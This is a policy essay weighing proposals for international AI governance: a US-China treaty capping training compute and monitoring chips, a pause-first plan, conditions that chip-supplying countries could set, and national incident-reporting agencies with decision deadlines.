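More appeals are unlikely to do much to raise awareness. At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Every government now knows that the others are worried. It would be more useful for the next secretary-general to publish a draft framework by a fixed date, because governments would then have to object to particular clauses instead of agreeing that someone should write a framework.

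### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Nate Soares works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

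Each member state would have four main obligations:

- Ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Approve and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations.
- Find the AI chips in its territory and move large collections into monitored facilities. Nobody else could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
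- Restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The checks focus on chips because training frontier AI models takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China could each verify compliance themselves, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions.

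Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and end America's lead. They consider these drawbacks better than racing to superintelligence. Bessent would presumably object most to losing the lead, though China would also give up its chance to take it.

Improvements in training methods are a harder problem, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today, and a state could train a dangerous model without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues respond that the coalition can change the limit and that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. This is only a partial answer. Chip limits would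 slow research on training methods, because testing a new method at scale takes chips, but a small secret team would be much harder to find than a data centre. The agreement could probably provide years of delay, but it might not provide the decades that its supporters think they may need.

The treaty's governing council would also begin with only the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues want it small enough to change the rules quickly. Other countries may not accept this arrangement. At the summit in Barbados, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

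### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States act before there is a treaty. Under its plan, as Lifland describes it, American labs would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps using the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

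The pause would start with American labs, so American officials could verify it. Lifland supports letting the government block training and placing outside evaluators in every lab. Checks on China would come only with the treaty.

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would also end a pause before China won, so the two disagree less about China than about how much time is needed to reduce the danger. In September, Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, the United States could not get even Amodei's extra year or two by itself without giving up its lead.

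The serious objection to pausing first is that it uses up America's lead while diplomats talk. If America is six months ahead and pauses for two, it is still four months ahead if the talks fail. But China gains by prolonging the talks, and people could argue for a long time about whether China "seems determined to race", which is Lifland's condition for resuming. A fixed end date would deal with this. For example, Congress could require labs to stop for 60 days and let the president extend the pause only if China had also stopped and allowed inspectors to confirm it.

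A fixed pause would also give China evidence of good faith that speeches can't, because a government that secretly meant to race would be unlikely to give up two months of a six-month lead just to look sincere.

### Countries that control chips and data centres

Countries without a frontier lab can still affect what the labs do. The chips in an AI data centre depend on companies in several countries, and labs increasingly train and run their models abroad. The conditions in this table are illustrative.

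| Who | What they control | A condition they could set |
|---|---|---|
| **The Netherlands** | ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips | Licences only for factories that record where their AI chips go |
| **Taiwan** | TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips | Every large order entered in a shared register |
| **South Korea** | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory in AI chips | The same register for memory |
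| **The United Arab Emirates** | Large AI data centres | No large training run without an inspector who can see how the chips are being used |
| **The European Union** | Access to about 450 million customers | No sales by labs that refuse outside testing |

A government could use customs officers, company records and inspectors at data centres to check whether these conditions were being met, and could withdraw a licence from anyone who broke them.

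The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, and the Netherlands also signed the Paris Call. Neither text mentions chips. By signing, the Dutch government asked companies, governments and the UN to act but did not mention its own power over AI, which hardly any other government has.

Fear of retaliation is a good reason for its caution. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China then blocked chip exports from Nexperia's factories in China, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. The United States could also put pressure on these countries if their conditions slowed American labs, and several of these countries depend on it for defence.

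Acting together would make retaliation harder, because China or the United States would have to punish several suppliers that it needs. Asking for records and inspections is also less provocative than refusing to sell. If the Dutch government asked this of every customer, Chinese and American alike, neither country could fairly accuse it of helping the other.

These conditions would miss the chips that labs already have, but that matters less if the stock of chips grows fast. If it doubles every year, chips sold from now on will make up half of the total after one year and three-quarters after two. ASML's machines also need regular maintenance, which gives the Netherlands some influence over those ASML has already sold. The conditions can't stop a lab from training a dangerous model on chips it owns, but they would give the parties to any later treaty a record of where most chips are. Without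 that record, Scher and colleagues' plan would need spies to find them.

### What one state can do by itself

A state can keep its promises without a treaty. Each country that signed the Paris Call could set up its channel for whistleblowers now and publish the name of the official who runs it. Norway has announced that frontier AI safety will be its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). It could use the year to get its neighbours to adopt a common form for incident reports. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that a state must use the means it has whether or not others do, and the same reasoning could apply to AI.

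Any state could also name one agency to receive reports of AI incidents and decide how to respond. From January 2027, an American lab may have to report the same incident to separate offices in California, New York and Illinois. Each office could reasonably assume that another was handling the incident, and none of them can stop a training run across the country.

Deciding how to respond to an incident report matters as much as receiving it. A law could give the head of the agency 48 hours to warn other companies, order the lab to stop the work involved, or record in writing why neither was necessary. If the 48 hours passed without a decision, the work would stay paused until there was one, so the agency could not allow it to resume by ignoring the report. American aviation has a milder rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the secretary of transportation a safety recommendation,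 the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of it.

A country without a frontier lab couldn't order an American company to stop training, but its agency could warn local companies and take reports from victims. An agency that heard only from labs would have learned about the July break-in late, because Hugging Face noticed it first.

Labs might hide incidents if reporting one meant a pause, so the penalty for hiding an incident, multiplied by the chance of discovery, has to be larger than the work lost to the pause. If a report leads to a five-day pause on average and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out, the penalty must be equivalent to more than 25 days of lost work. If reports from victims and employees raise that chance to 50%, a penalty equivalent to just over 10 days is enough.
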